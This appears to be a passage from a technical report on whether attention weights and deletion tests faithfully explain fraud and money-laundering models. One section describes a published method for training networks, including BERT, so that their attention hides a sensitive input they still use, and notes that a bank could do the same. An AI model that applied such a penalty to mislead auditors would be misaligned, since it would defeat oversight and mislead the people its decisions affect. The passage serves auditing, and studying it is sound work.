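The commercial case for such models is strong. In a four-month online experiment, Ant's model cut the company's overall loss rate by 37.88% compared with the older tree-based model. Pretraining also reduces the need for fraud labels. The pretrained model, using a quarter of the labels, outperformed a version that Han and colleagues trained from scratch on all of them.

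Fernández Rodríguez and colleagues write that their approach "hinders explainability", which they accept in exchange for better performance. *TransactionGPT* lists what a foundation model for payments should accommodate: complex and varied data, the differing requirements of many applications, and strict limits on cost and delay. The list doesn't include explanation, unless it counts as one of the applications' requirements. Visa's experiments measure how well the model predicts the next merchant and amount and how well it detects abnormal behaviour, with response time as a practical constraint.

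Pretraining also changes what attention weights might explain. The Italian bank's model reads up to 1,024 past transactions and predicts the next one, including its hour, amount range and network operator. The system then compares this prediction with the actual payment, which looks suspicious if the model gave its details a low probability. Each field gets a surprise value that reflects how unlikely the model considered it, and a small classifier combines these values into a fraud score. Because the model uses attention before the comparison, the weights can at best show which past transactions influenced the prediction, not how the new payment differed from it. The surprise values might be more useful to an analyst, since they could show that the amount was ordinary but the network operator very unlikely.

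If a firm instead fine-tunes a pretrained model directly on fraud labels, the attention weights may shift towards events that matter for fraud. But many of them will have originally helped the model predict where the customer would shop next, and the weights don't show which of the two purposes they serve.

### Different weights, same prediction

The dispute over attention as explanation began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on ten text datasets, mostly using a bidirectional recurrent network followed by a single attention layer.

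They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by the effect of leaving each word out, then compared the rankings. The average correlation between attention and gradients (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order and 0 no relation) ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across datasets and classes. When they kept the same kind of attention but replaced the recurrent layer with one that processed each word separately, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.79. This comparison is probably the most useful part of the paper for fraud detection, because it suggests that the recurrent layer's mixing of information across words is a main cause of the disagreement.

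Low agreement between attention and another measure doesn't prove that attention is the one that is wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method depends on assumptions about what it means for an input to be absent or what to compare it with. They cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations was below 0.5. Jain and Wallace found, however, that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

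To test the second expectation, they shuffled each text's attention weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. The change was often tiny, even for texts where one word had most of the weight. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In a negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. A reader shown the second set of weights would have formed a very different and less plausible idea of the model's reasons.

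The pattern held only partly for one dataset, used to predict from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient had diabetes. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only weights close to the originals, but when it predicted no diabetes, the weights were easy to replace. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are precise indicators of diabetes, so a model that stops attending to them loses its evidence. Fraud might well be similar, with a few telling events among many ordinary ones.

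### Removing weights from hierarchical networks

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) reports an experiment on the architecture closest to the South American bank's. A hierarchical attention network for text weighs the words in each sentence and then the sentences in the document, much as the bank's model weighs fields and then events. Serrano and Smith trained these networks, and flat ones that weigh all words at once, to sort questions by topic and predict review ratings. They tested only the last layer of attention, which corresponds to the weights on events in the bank's model.

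In "Is Attention Interpretable?", Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the final classification layer. Everything before the attention layer stayed fixed, so the test only checks whether the weights correctly rank that layer's inputs by their influence on the output. This is a minimal requirement, since even a perfect result wouldn't show that the weights identify the right words in the original text.

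Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. When the random sentence mattered more, the two weights tended to be close. But in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because the documents averaged only 4 to 16 sentences. They suspect the evidence was spread over several sentences, any one of which would have been enough for the same decision.

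They then removed items one after another until the decision changed, ordering them by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, by the product of the two, or at random. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. In all 16 networks that mixed their inputs before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. The product order often did slightly better than the gradient order.

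In networks without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, and decisions changed after far fewer removals. This fairly favourable result applies most directly to the bank model, which also keeps its events separate until the final average. For networks with recurrent layers, such as Alipay's, the less favourable results apply.

The product of weight and gradient should do well because, in the simple case with a linear output, the gradient of $z$ with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $s_t$. The product is then $\alpha_t s_t$, which is exactly what the event adds to the raw score. Serrano and Smith's networks also had a linear final layer, though with several classes.

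### What counts as a fair alternative

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (August 2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted Jain and Wallace's findings on correlation but objected to their search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace bypassed that calculation and chose new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce them. Unsurprisingly, many weightings can also give the same result when many inputs feed into a single number, as in two-way classification.

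The fraud example supports this objection. Two sets of weights gave the score of 0.41, but the model computed only one of them, and the contributions calculated from that set are correct even though the other set gives the same score. Fraud scoring is a two-way classification, so a search like Jain and Wallace's would find alternative weights for almost any history, and a validator would learn little from it.

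Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests that they considered fairer. The first is to train the network with all attention weights fixed at the same value. If it performs as well as it does with learned weights, learning the weights added nothing and there is no point in reading them. On two sets of news articles, learned attention improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by less than 0.01. On the diabetes task, it raised the score from 0.706 to 0.775. The South American bank's event attention passes this test comfortably, as the comparison with a plain average showed, but its field attention only just passes.

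Next they trained eight copies of the same network from different random starting points. The weights were similar across copies for short film reviews but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's very different alternative weights for those patients less impressive. A bank that regularly retrains its model may likewise get equally accurate versions that highlight different events for the same payment, in which case an analyst's file note depends partly on chance.

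They also froze the recurrent network's attention weights and used them to guide a much simpler model that processed each word separately. On the diabetes task, the simple model reached an F1 score of 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.404 with equal weights. So the recurrent network's attention weights did contain information about which words mattered, and a different model could use it.

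Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. Because a real model produces these weights, the test meets their own objection. On long film reviews, the difference between the two sets of weights was close to the maximum (0.615 out of 0.69), while the F1 score barely moved, from 0.902 to 0.905. On the diabetes task, a similar difference came with a large drop in the F1 score, from 0.775 to 0.690. The weights for patients with diabetes were the hardest to replace, as they had expected for a detection task in which positives are the minority.

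"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) concludes that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that its results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful account. That reading of the evidence seems right to me, but the title may have led some readers to expect a stronger defence of attention than the paper gives.

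### Training a network to hide what it uses

In September 2019, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can produce misleading weights on purpose. They chose a set of "impermissible" words, such as gendered pronouns and titles, and added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\left(1 - \sum_{t} \alpha_t m_t\right)$$

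Here $m_t$ is 1 for an impermissible word and 0 for any other, so the sum is the total attention on impermissible words. The penalty is zero when that total is zero and grows without limit as the total approaches one. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, in data that Pruthi and colleagues had adjusted so that gender was a helpful clue. A recurrent network with normal training put 50.3% of its attention on gendered words and was right 96.4% of the time. With the penalty, that attention fell to 0.08%, but accuracy did not change. A network given biographies without the gendered words was right 93.3% of the time, so the penalised network must still have been using them.

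The same thing happened with BERT, a widely used language transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. An auditor might check each head for a focus on gender, so Pruthi and colleagues also penalised the highest attention in any single head. That maximum fell from 99.7% to under 0.001%, and accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. The method worked less well for the two simpler networks on a sentiment task where the impermissible words were the entire film review. They lost much of their accuracy, while BERT did not.

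Some of the networks kept the information by passing it to neighbouring words. Pruthi and colleagues ran a test in which pronouns alone determined the label. When they set the remaining attention on pronouns to zero after training, the recurrent network still got over 99% of cases right. A network that did not mix information between words fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Training had instead made its pronoun vectors much longer, so that even a tiny weight was enough for them to determine the prediction. In the terms of the simple case, training had lowered $\alpha_t$ and raised $s_t$.

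Three graduate students then judged from highlighted biographies whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of predictions with the ordinary weights and for none with the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. Three people is a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly, and probably no one could have done better from the highlights alone.

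The method doesn't depend on language, so a bank that wanted to hide its model's use of the customer's age or nationality could apply the same penalty to those fields' weights. In the South American bank's design, field embeddings pass through six nonlinear layers after the weighted average, so a longer embedding could make up for a smaller weight. Pruthi and colleagues didn't try this on payment data, and the possibility is no reason to assume that banks do it. But a low weight on a sensitive field is not evidence that the model ignores the field.

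### Attention as an ingredient

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides of the 2019 debate had argued mainly from experiments, and approaches the question mathematically. For the single-layer case, a short derivation already shows why attention and gradients can disagree. If the relevance number $r_t$ behind an event's weight rises slightly, the softmax takes weight from all the other events, and the raw score changes at the rate

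$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial r_t} = \alpha_t\,(s_t - z)$$

This gradient has the same form as the "pull" in the previous section's table. An event with a large weight has no pull if its $s_t$ equals the average. Attention and the gradient can therefore rank events in opposite orders without either being wrong, because they measure different things.

Later work has mostly stopped asking whether attention is an explanation and tried to combine it with other signals. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, extend the product of weight and gradient to whole transformers. For a class $k$ they compute

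$$M_k = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\ell h} \circ \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(G_k^{\ell h}\right)$$

where $A^{\ell h}$ is the weight table of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, $G_k^{\ell h}$ holds the gradients of the class's raw score with respect to those weights, $\circ$ multiplies matching entries, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They then feed these values into the formula for Shapley values, which give each input its average effect over all orders in which the inputs could be added.

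They compared the results with established methods on three text classification datasets, both by masking the words each method ranked highest and by keeping only those words. Versions based on attention alone did notably worse than the rest. The best gradient-weighted version matched SHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values, to within the margin of error. That version needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas SHAP runs the model many times. With a limit of 250 milliseconds per payment, that difference could determine whether a firm can show an explanation at all.

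The Shapley label overstates what this version does, though. Eggen and colleagues point out that its formula adds up the values in $M_k$ for the words, so the Shapley calculation returns the same values up to a constant factor. The gradient-weighted attention itself is what performed well. The ReLU step would also be awkward in fraud detection because it discards everything that lowers the score, and an analyst who has to dismiss mostly false alarms needs to see those events.

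Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trains a small network to turn attention into importance scores. For each word, the network takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer (12 from the summary position to the word and 12 in the other direction) and predicts whether a person would mark the word as a reason for the label. On three tasks not used in its training, its F1 scores for agreement with human annotators were between 0.398 and 0.473, 14% to 31% better than the best of thirteen other methods on each task.

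These scores measure plausibility. Mihaila defends this choice by arguing that faithfulness tests have serious flaws, such as feeding the model unnatural inputs, and that human judgement matters most in high-stakes uses. But a method that learns to highlight what people expect will tend to leave out the unexpected. If it had been trained on fraud analysts' notes, it would have learned to highlight the new device and the large transfer, but probably not the client's age. Mihaila also trained and tested the method only on correct predictions, so its results don't cover false alarms.

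### From text to transactions

The algebra is the same for card payments as for words, so no new experiment is needed to apply it. A weight on a recurrent state covers more than one event, a long vector can offset a small weight, and many sets of weights can produce the same score. How often this misleads people about real fraud alerts is an empirical question, and none of the experiments from 2019 to 2026 described above used payment histories.

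Results for fraud could differ from those for text in either direction. It is encouraging that the South American bank's histories averaged 28 events, far fewer than the 179 words of a typical film review, and that fraud is a detection task like diabetes, where the weights on positive cases were relatively hard to replace. But about 17% of the diabetes training cases were positive, compared with less than 0.1% of the bank's events, and nobody can tell from the text experiments whether the pattern holds at such low rates.

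Payment histories probably also contain more near-duplicates than prose does, and the softmax splits weight among them. If a history contains ten identical payment attempts by a fraudster, each with a relevance number of 2, and a login with a relevance number of 2.5, the login gets a weight of 0.14 and each attempt gets 0.09. A list sorted by weight would put the login first, although the attempts together hold 86% of the attention. Removing any one attempt would hardly change the score, for the same reason that removing one sentence rarely changed the decisions of the models Serrano and Smith tested.

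The large payment transformers have been studied the least. Serrano and Smith said they had not examined self-attention. Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on language models that, unlike a transaction decoder, were not restricted to attending to earlier events. A firm that shows rollout weights from a transaction decoder would therefore be relying on the method under conditions in which they did not test it.

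In the additive event-score design, unlike in these networks, an event's weight limits how much removing it can change the overall score. Removing an event with weight $\alpha$ and event score $p$ changes the overall score by $\alpha(q - p)$, where $q$ is the weighted average of the remaining events' scores, provided their fields stay the same. Because $q$ and $p$ both lie between 0 and 1, the change is at most $\alpha$ in either direction. An event with a weight of 0.01 therefore moved the score by at most 0.01, although an event with a large weight may still have had little influence. This guarantee requires the network to score each event separately, whereas a transformer combines information from different events starting in its first layer.

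## How to test whether an explanation is faithful on fraud data

In a recurrent network or a transformer, an event with a small attention weight can still have a large influence on the score, so a bank that shows these weights has to test them. The most direct way is to remove the highlighted events and score the history again. If those events drove the alert, the score should fall. This *deletion test* doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which events look suspicious. It can still mislead, mainly because the tester has to decide how to represent a history with events missing and how large a fall counts as evidence.

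### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for text models that have since become standard. Let $f(x)$ be the fraud score of a history $x$, and let $R$ be the events that the explanation ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R)$$

where $x \setminus R$ is the history without those events and $f(R)$ is the score when only those events remain. Comprehensiveness is the score lost when the highlighted events go, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the score lost when everything else goes. Here a low value is good, because it means the highlighted events keep most of the score by themselves.

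Both numbers depend on how many events the explanation may include. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages over explanations that cover 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the input. For the South American bank's average history of 28 events, that would mean 2, 3, 6 and 14 events.

The three-event history from the earlier sections, with its score of 0.41, shows what the measures reveal when the explanation is a single event.

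| Event | Weight | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 0.6 | 0.875 | −0.465 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Change of details | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| Payment | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.80 | −0.39 |

The login has the largest weight, but removing it more than doubles the score. Removing the change of details halves the score, and removing the payment lowers it slightly. So the ranking by weight is wrong about what supports the alert, because it puts the only event that counts against fraud first.

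A fuller version of the test removes events one at a time, in ranked order, and records the score after each removal. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, calls this incremental deletion. If the ranking is good, the score falls early.

| Order of removal | All three events | One removed | Two removed |
|---|---|---|---|
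| Highest weight first | 0.41 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| Highest contribution first | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average over random orders | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

In this example, ranking events by attention weight does worse than choosing them at random, while ranking them by contribution (the weight multiplied by the event's own score) does as well as any order can.

The standard formulas can mislead, however, when an alert's fraud score is below 0.5. Both DeYoung and colleagues and Hase and colleagues measure the model's confidence in whichever class it predicted. With two classes, a fraud score of 0.41 means that the model predicts "genuine" with a confidence of 0.59. Removing the login cuts that confidence to 0.125, so the login gets a comprehensiveness of +0.465 and the ranking by weight looks excellent. The calculation is correct, because the login is the main reason the model predicts "genuine".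 But if the bank's alert threshold is 0.4, this transaction is an alert, and the analyst wants to know what pushed the score up. A validator who runs standard software on such alerts has to make it measure the fraud score instead of the confidence in the predicted class.

### What a history looks like with an event missing

The South American bank's network scores every event separately, so a tester can remove an event without replacing it, and the weights of the remaining events grow until they sum to one again. In a recurrent network or a transformer, the tester has to delete the event and close the gap, replace it with an average event, or block the model's attention to it. Each choice can change the score for reasons unrelated to the event's importance.

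Testing an explanation by removing events causes particular problems with payment histories. Many models read fields that summarise other events, such as the number of payments in the last 24 hours. If the tester removes a payment but leaves those counts unchanged, the model can still detect it. Removing an event also lengthens the time gap between its neighbours, which changes the input to a model like Alipay's that uses the gaps directly. A history with most of its events missing also looks like a new customer's. If new customers carry more risk, the score may rise after a deletion even though the removed events had nothing to do with fraud.

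Researchers usually describe this as a problem of *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning inputs unlike anything in the training data. Hase and colleagues object that the model never learned how to treat such inputs, so its response depends partly on the random numbers at the start of training and on settings the developers chose for other reasons. People who read an explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. The more common objection is that nobody can tell whether the score changed because information disappeared or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues think this is not quite right, because for one trained model it is clear that the tester replaced some inputs and the prediction changed.

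They give the example of a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a special mask symbol. Every word's measured importance then depends on the model's output for the mask symbol by itself, which is largely arbitrary because the symbol never appeared in training. A fraud model trained only on long histories could give similarly arbitrary output when a sufficiency test reduces its input to one login.

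They address this by also training the model on reduced inputs. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the words. Across six datasets, accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on average, and the models became much more robust to missing words. The method should carry over to transaction histories. A fraudulent history may lose the only event that points to fraud and still keep the label "fraud", but because the removal is random, the model learns how likely fraud is given the events that remain, which is the quantity a deletion test needs. The bank would also have to use the retrained model for its real payments, so that the model it tests is the one it runs.

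An older solution, also covered in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, is to remove the highest-ranked inputs from the whole dataset and train a new model on what is left. If the new model does badly, the removed inputs were informative. But this method only evaluates large sets of explanations together, and it has the same problem of testing a different model, so it can't support a statement about one customer's alert.

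The choice of what replaces the removed inputs can reverse the ranking of explanations. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested explanations of models that find defects in images of silicon wafers. When they filled the removed regions with zeros, attention rollout on a transformer had an area under the deletion curve of 0.211, compared with 0.432 to 0.525 for the usual gradient-based heatmaps on three other networks (smaller is better). When they filled the regions with a blurred version of the image, the order reversed. They conclude that faithfulness is a property of the combination of model, explanation method and replacement, not of the explanation method alone. This may also partly explain why, as Sarpong and Commey report, evaluations on the same benchmarks have disagreed about which method is most faithful.

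A bank can at least check whether its conclusion changes when it uses different replacement values. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes a test with three kinds of replacement: all zeros, a uniform value, and the average training value for that position in the series. If attention scores better than another method with zeros but worse with averages, the bank has learned little about either method.

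### Repeated events, rare fraud and missing baselines

When a history contains repeated events, removing just one can hide their importance. In the previous section's history of ten identical payment attempts and one login, suppose that each attempt has an event score of 0.9 and the login 0.1. The overall score is 0.79. It falls to 0.78 without one attempt, to 0.40 without nine, and to 0.10 without all ten. A test that removes events one at a time would therefore make every attempt look unimportant, but in a sufficiency test any single attempt on its own scores 0.90. A tester should report both measures and remove near-identical events as a group.

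Because fraud is rare, it makes more sense to sample from the alerts than from all payments, and to report real frauds and false alarms separately. At the European card fraud rate, a random sample of 10,000 payments would contain one or two frauds, and nearly all the rest would have scores so close to zero that they could hardly fall any further.

Missed frauds need a separate test. *NLLog* (2026), which presents a system for detecting anomalies in computer logs, tests explanations on two datasets, but its deletion results for one of them cover only the anomalies that the system caught. The missed anomalies started with scores near zero, and dividing by such a score makes the results unstable. For example, a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 counts as a 50% drop. Excluding these cases is reasonable, but it leaves their explanations untested. For a missed fraud, it is more useful to look for events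 whose removal raises the score, because those events kept it low.

Even among alerts, the starting score matters. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) found that deletion results depended on how strongly the model had detected the pedestrian before anything was deleted, and recommends comparing only cases of similar strength. After this adjustment, the same explanation method still got different results on two collections of driving footage. A bank should probably not assume that a test on one country's payments holds for another's.

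The size of a fall in score can also be misleading when the score starts very high. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is the same size as a fall from 0.50 to 0.41, but the first cuts the odds of fraud from 99 to 1 down to 9 to 1, while the second cuts them by less than a third. Comparing odds, or counting how often the removal takes the score below the alert threshold, would distinguish the two.

The most important part of a removal test is a random baseline. Removing enough of any history changes its score, so a large fall means little until it is compared with the fall from random removal. *PROVEX* (2025), a system that explains alerts about computer intrusions, reports a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15. Both look very good, but the results table doesn't include randomly chosen explanations of the same size. *NLLog* does include random and bottom-ranked controls. On the same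 dataset, removing the top-ranked log sentences lowered the anomaly score by 0.547 on average. In the reverse test, which adds sentences to an empty input, the top-ranked sentence beat a random one by only 0.029. The two tests measure different things, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the small margin over random is a reason not to read too much into the large fall.

A tougher baseline is random search, which tries many random sets of inputs and keeps the one that scores best on the measure. Hase and colleagues gave every method the same amount of computing and found that only their own search procedure, and none of the widely used methods, consistently beat random search.

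An explanation method that clearly beats random removal on average may still do poorly on individual cases. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested explanations on 30 sales series, and removing inputs in order of importance changed the forecasts much faster than removing them at random. But the advantage varied so much between series that its standard deviation was about as large as its average. If fraud alerts vary as much, a method could pass its validation and still give wrong explanations for many of the alerts an analyst reviews.

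### When retraining changes the explanation

If a retrained model highlights different events for the same payment, both explanations may still be faithful, each to its own model. Suppose a takeover history contains both a new device and a change of details, and either would be enough for a high score. One version of the model might learn to rely on the device and another on the change of details.

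If copies of a model highlight different events for the same alert, their explanations may be incomplete or the copies may rely on different events. To find out which, a bank could train five copies that differ only in their random starting point, give them the same alerts, and record how many of the top three events they have in common. Where two copies disagree, the bank could delete the events that copy A highlights and rescore the history with both copies. If B's score falls as far as A's, both copies use those events and B's explanation left them out. If B's score hardly changes, the models differ, and a better explanation method would not make their explanations agree.

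Even if the models differ, an analyst's file note still depends on the training run. Recording the facts of the transaction history would be safer, because they don't change when the model does.

Published tests mostly show that a method's average result is reliable across random seeds, but not that two trained copies of a model would highlight the same inputs for the same case, which is harder to establish. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* repeats its test with several seeds, and its attribution method beats random removal with every one. Jia and colleagues use three seeds.

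### Attention and known laundering rings

Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, compared attention weights with another explanation method on financial transactions. They used artificial data from IBM, with 5.08 million transactions among 518,573 accounts over 18 days. About 0.1% of the transactions are money laundering. IBM knows which laundering transactions belong to the same ring because it generated the data. Real banks almost never have that information.

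Their models take as input a network of accounts linked by transactions. Each layer recomputes an account's vector as a weighted average over its neighbours, with attention weights that sum to one for each account. They trained a small version, a larger version, and an improved version of the larger one that also passes information against the direction of payment. The improved version detected laundering with an average precision of 65%, compared with 34% for the larger version and 26% for the small one.

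The test used five laundering transactions for each of eight patterns, such as "fan-in", where many accounts pay into one, and "cycle", where the money returns to its starting point. The transactions surrounding each one were ranked in three ways: by raw attention weights averaged over the model's heads, by GNNExplainer, and at random. GNNExplainer is a post-hoc method that searches for the part of the transaction network that best preserves the model's prediction. From each ranking, the test kept as many top transactions as there were in the laundering ring and measured their overlap with the ring, calculated as the number of transactions in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

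The results for the improved model are below. The second column gives the share of each ring that was close enough for the model to read. Shahbazi and colleagues left out the eighth pattern because that share was zero.

| Pattern | Ring within reach | GNNExplainer | Attention | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 88% | 18.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Fan-in | 100% | 34.8% | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| Fan-out | 100% | 16.7% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
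| Gather-scatter | 100% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| "Random" | 54% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| Scatter-gather | 100% | 19.7% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Stack | 24% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | | **21.4%** | **10.5%** | **1.0%** |

In this table, GNNExplainer scored 21.4%, attention 10.5% and random choice 1.0%, so GNNExplainer did about twice as well as attention. The paper's abstract is misleading because it gives the comparison with the attention and random baselines as "21.4% vs. 1.0%", and a reader could easily take 1.0% as the result for attention.

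Attention did worse than GNNExplainer on six of the seven patterns. The exception was gather-scatter, where many accounts pay one account that then pays many others; attention did better there in all three models. On scatter-gather, where one account pays many intermediaries who all pay the same final account, attention did worse than random choice in all three models. More than half of attention's total comes from the pattern that the dataset calls "random".

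With five cases per pattern, one or two unusual transactions could produce any of these differences. The comparison across all 35 cases is more reliable. For every model, GNNExplainer beat attention and attention beat random choice by more than chance would explain, although the small model's result for attention over random choice only just passed the usual significance threshold. Shahbazi and colleagues trained each network once, so it is unknown how much the figures would change with retraining.

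One possible reason for attention's weak results is how the weights were used. The attention formula makes the weights sum to one separately for each account. An account's only link therefore gets a weight of 1, however ordinary it is, while a suspicious transfer into a busy account shares that total with dozens of others. As a result, a single list of raw weights from different accounts favours links to quiet accounts.

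Overlap with the laundering ring, which Shahbazi and colleagues call faithfulness, measures how well an explanation matches the crime rather than how the model reached its prediction. DeYoung and colleagues make the same distinction for text, where an explanation that matches the evidence people marked is plausible but not necessarily faithful. The IBM rings are a better reference than human opinion because they are known to be correct, but they still describe only what the launderers did.

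Suppose the model flagged a transfer because of its unusual payment format and did not use the rest of the ring. A faithful explanation would point to the format and have no overlap with the ring, while a method that always highlighted the ring, whatever the model did, would score 100%. This is a realistic concern because a good deal of the laundering in this data can be detected without tracing any ring. The study also includes a set of decision trees that uses only the details of the transaction and some summary figures about the two accounts, without the network. Its average precision was 38%, better than two of the three network models.

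The overlap also rose with model quality. For GNNExplainer, it averaged about 12% on the small model, 14% on the larger one and 21% on the improved one. Shahbazi and colleagues take this to mean that the improved model has the most faithful explanations. It could equally mean that the weaker models used the rings less and GNNExplainer's explanations correctly reflected this.

The results still matter to an investigator, who wants to find the other transactions in the scheme. GNNExplainer was clearly more useful than attention for this, though on average only 31% of the transactions it highlighted belonged to the ring. Shahbazi and colleagues could have tested faithfulness by deleting the transactions that each method ranked highest and scoring the payment again. *PROVEX* ran this kind of test on GNNExplainer's explanations of intrusion alerts. Without such a test, the low overlap isn't evidence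 that the attention weights are unfaithful to the model.

### Attention in company reports

Tan and Kok (2025), in *Explainable AI for Comprehensive Risk Assessment for Financial Reports*, did run a deletion test on hierarchical attention, with a more favourable outcome. Their model, TinyXRA, reads the section of a US company's annual report in which managers discuss the business, and rates the company low, medium or high on four measures, such as how much its share price will fluctuate. A small transformer language model weighs the words in each sentence. A recurrent network then reads the sentences forwards and backwards, and a second level of attention weighs them.

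Tan and Kok removed growing shares of the highest-attention words and, in a separate test, of the highest-attention sentences. They ran both tests for every year from 2018 to 2024, with five random seeds. Performance fell in every year and on every measure, usually steeply at first and then more slowly, which suggests that the most highly weighted words and sentences mattered more than those removed later.

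But Tan and Kok don't report what happens when the same share of words is removed at random, so the size of attention's advantage over random selection is unknown. They also acknowledge that the raw weights are often higher for punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of". Removing those can leave broken sentences unlike the ones the model trained on, which may cause part of the fall in performance. Because they measured performance over thousands of reports, the result doesn't show that the highlighted sentences explain any particular company's rating.

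In another experiment, they replaced the hierarchical structure with a plain average of all the word vectors. The F1 score for share price fluctuation in 2024 fell from 76.0% to 74.5%. When they took the largest value in each position of the vectors instead of the average, it was 76.1%. So the model did use the text it attended to, but a model without those weights could predict fluctuation about equally well.

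TinyXRA's final layer is linear, so each sentence vector adds exactly $\alpha_t s_t$, the product from the previous section, to the risk score. Tan and Kok rank sentences by the weight $\alpha_t$ alone. In the three-event example, ranking by weight and ranking by such a product gave opposite results. Running the deletion test on both rankings would take very little extra work.

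## How Shapley values explain a transaction history, and where they fail

In most networks with attention, the weights can't be converted into shares of the score. *Shapley values* divide the score exactly, and they work with any model that can score an altered history. They can be negative, so they also identify events that lowered the score. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. In fraud detection, the players are events or fields, and the winnings are the score.

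### Three events in six orders

Let $N$ be the set of all $m$ events in a history, and let $v(S)$ be the model's score when only the events in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of event $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in score when event $i$ is added to the events in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the events in $S$ come before $i$. So the Shapley value of event $i$ is the average change in score when $i$ is added, taken over every order in which the events can be added one at a time.

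The earlier example history has a login, a change of details and a payment, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and event scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. Absent events are left out, as in the deletion tests. The calculation also needs the model's score for an empty history, assumed here to be 0.05.

| Order of joining | Login | Change of details | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login, change, payment | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.04 |
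| Login, payment, change | +0.05 | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| Change, login, payment | −0.53 | +0.85 | +0.04 |
| Change, payment, login | −0.47 | +0.85 | −0.03 |
| Payment, login, change | −0.60 | +0.21 | +0.75 |
| Payment, change, login | −0.47 | +0.08 | +0.75 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.33** | **+0.41** | **+0.28** |

The three values add up to 0.36, the difference between the full history's score of 0.41 and the empty history's 0.05. They always add up to this difference because the steps in each row lead from the empty history to the full one. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) checked the sum in 3,240 explanations and found no discrepancy larger than a rounding error, but notes that the sum holds by construction and does not show whether the values are stable.

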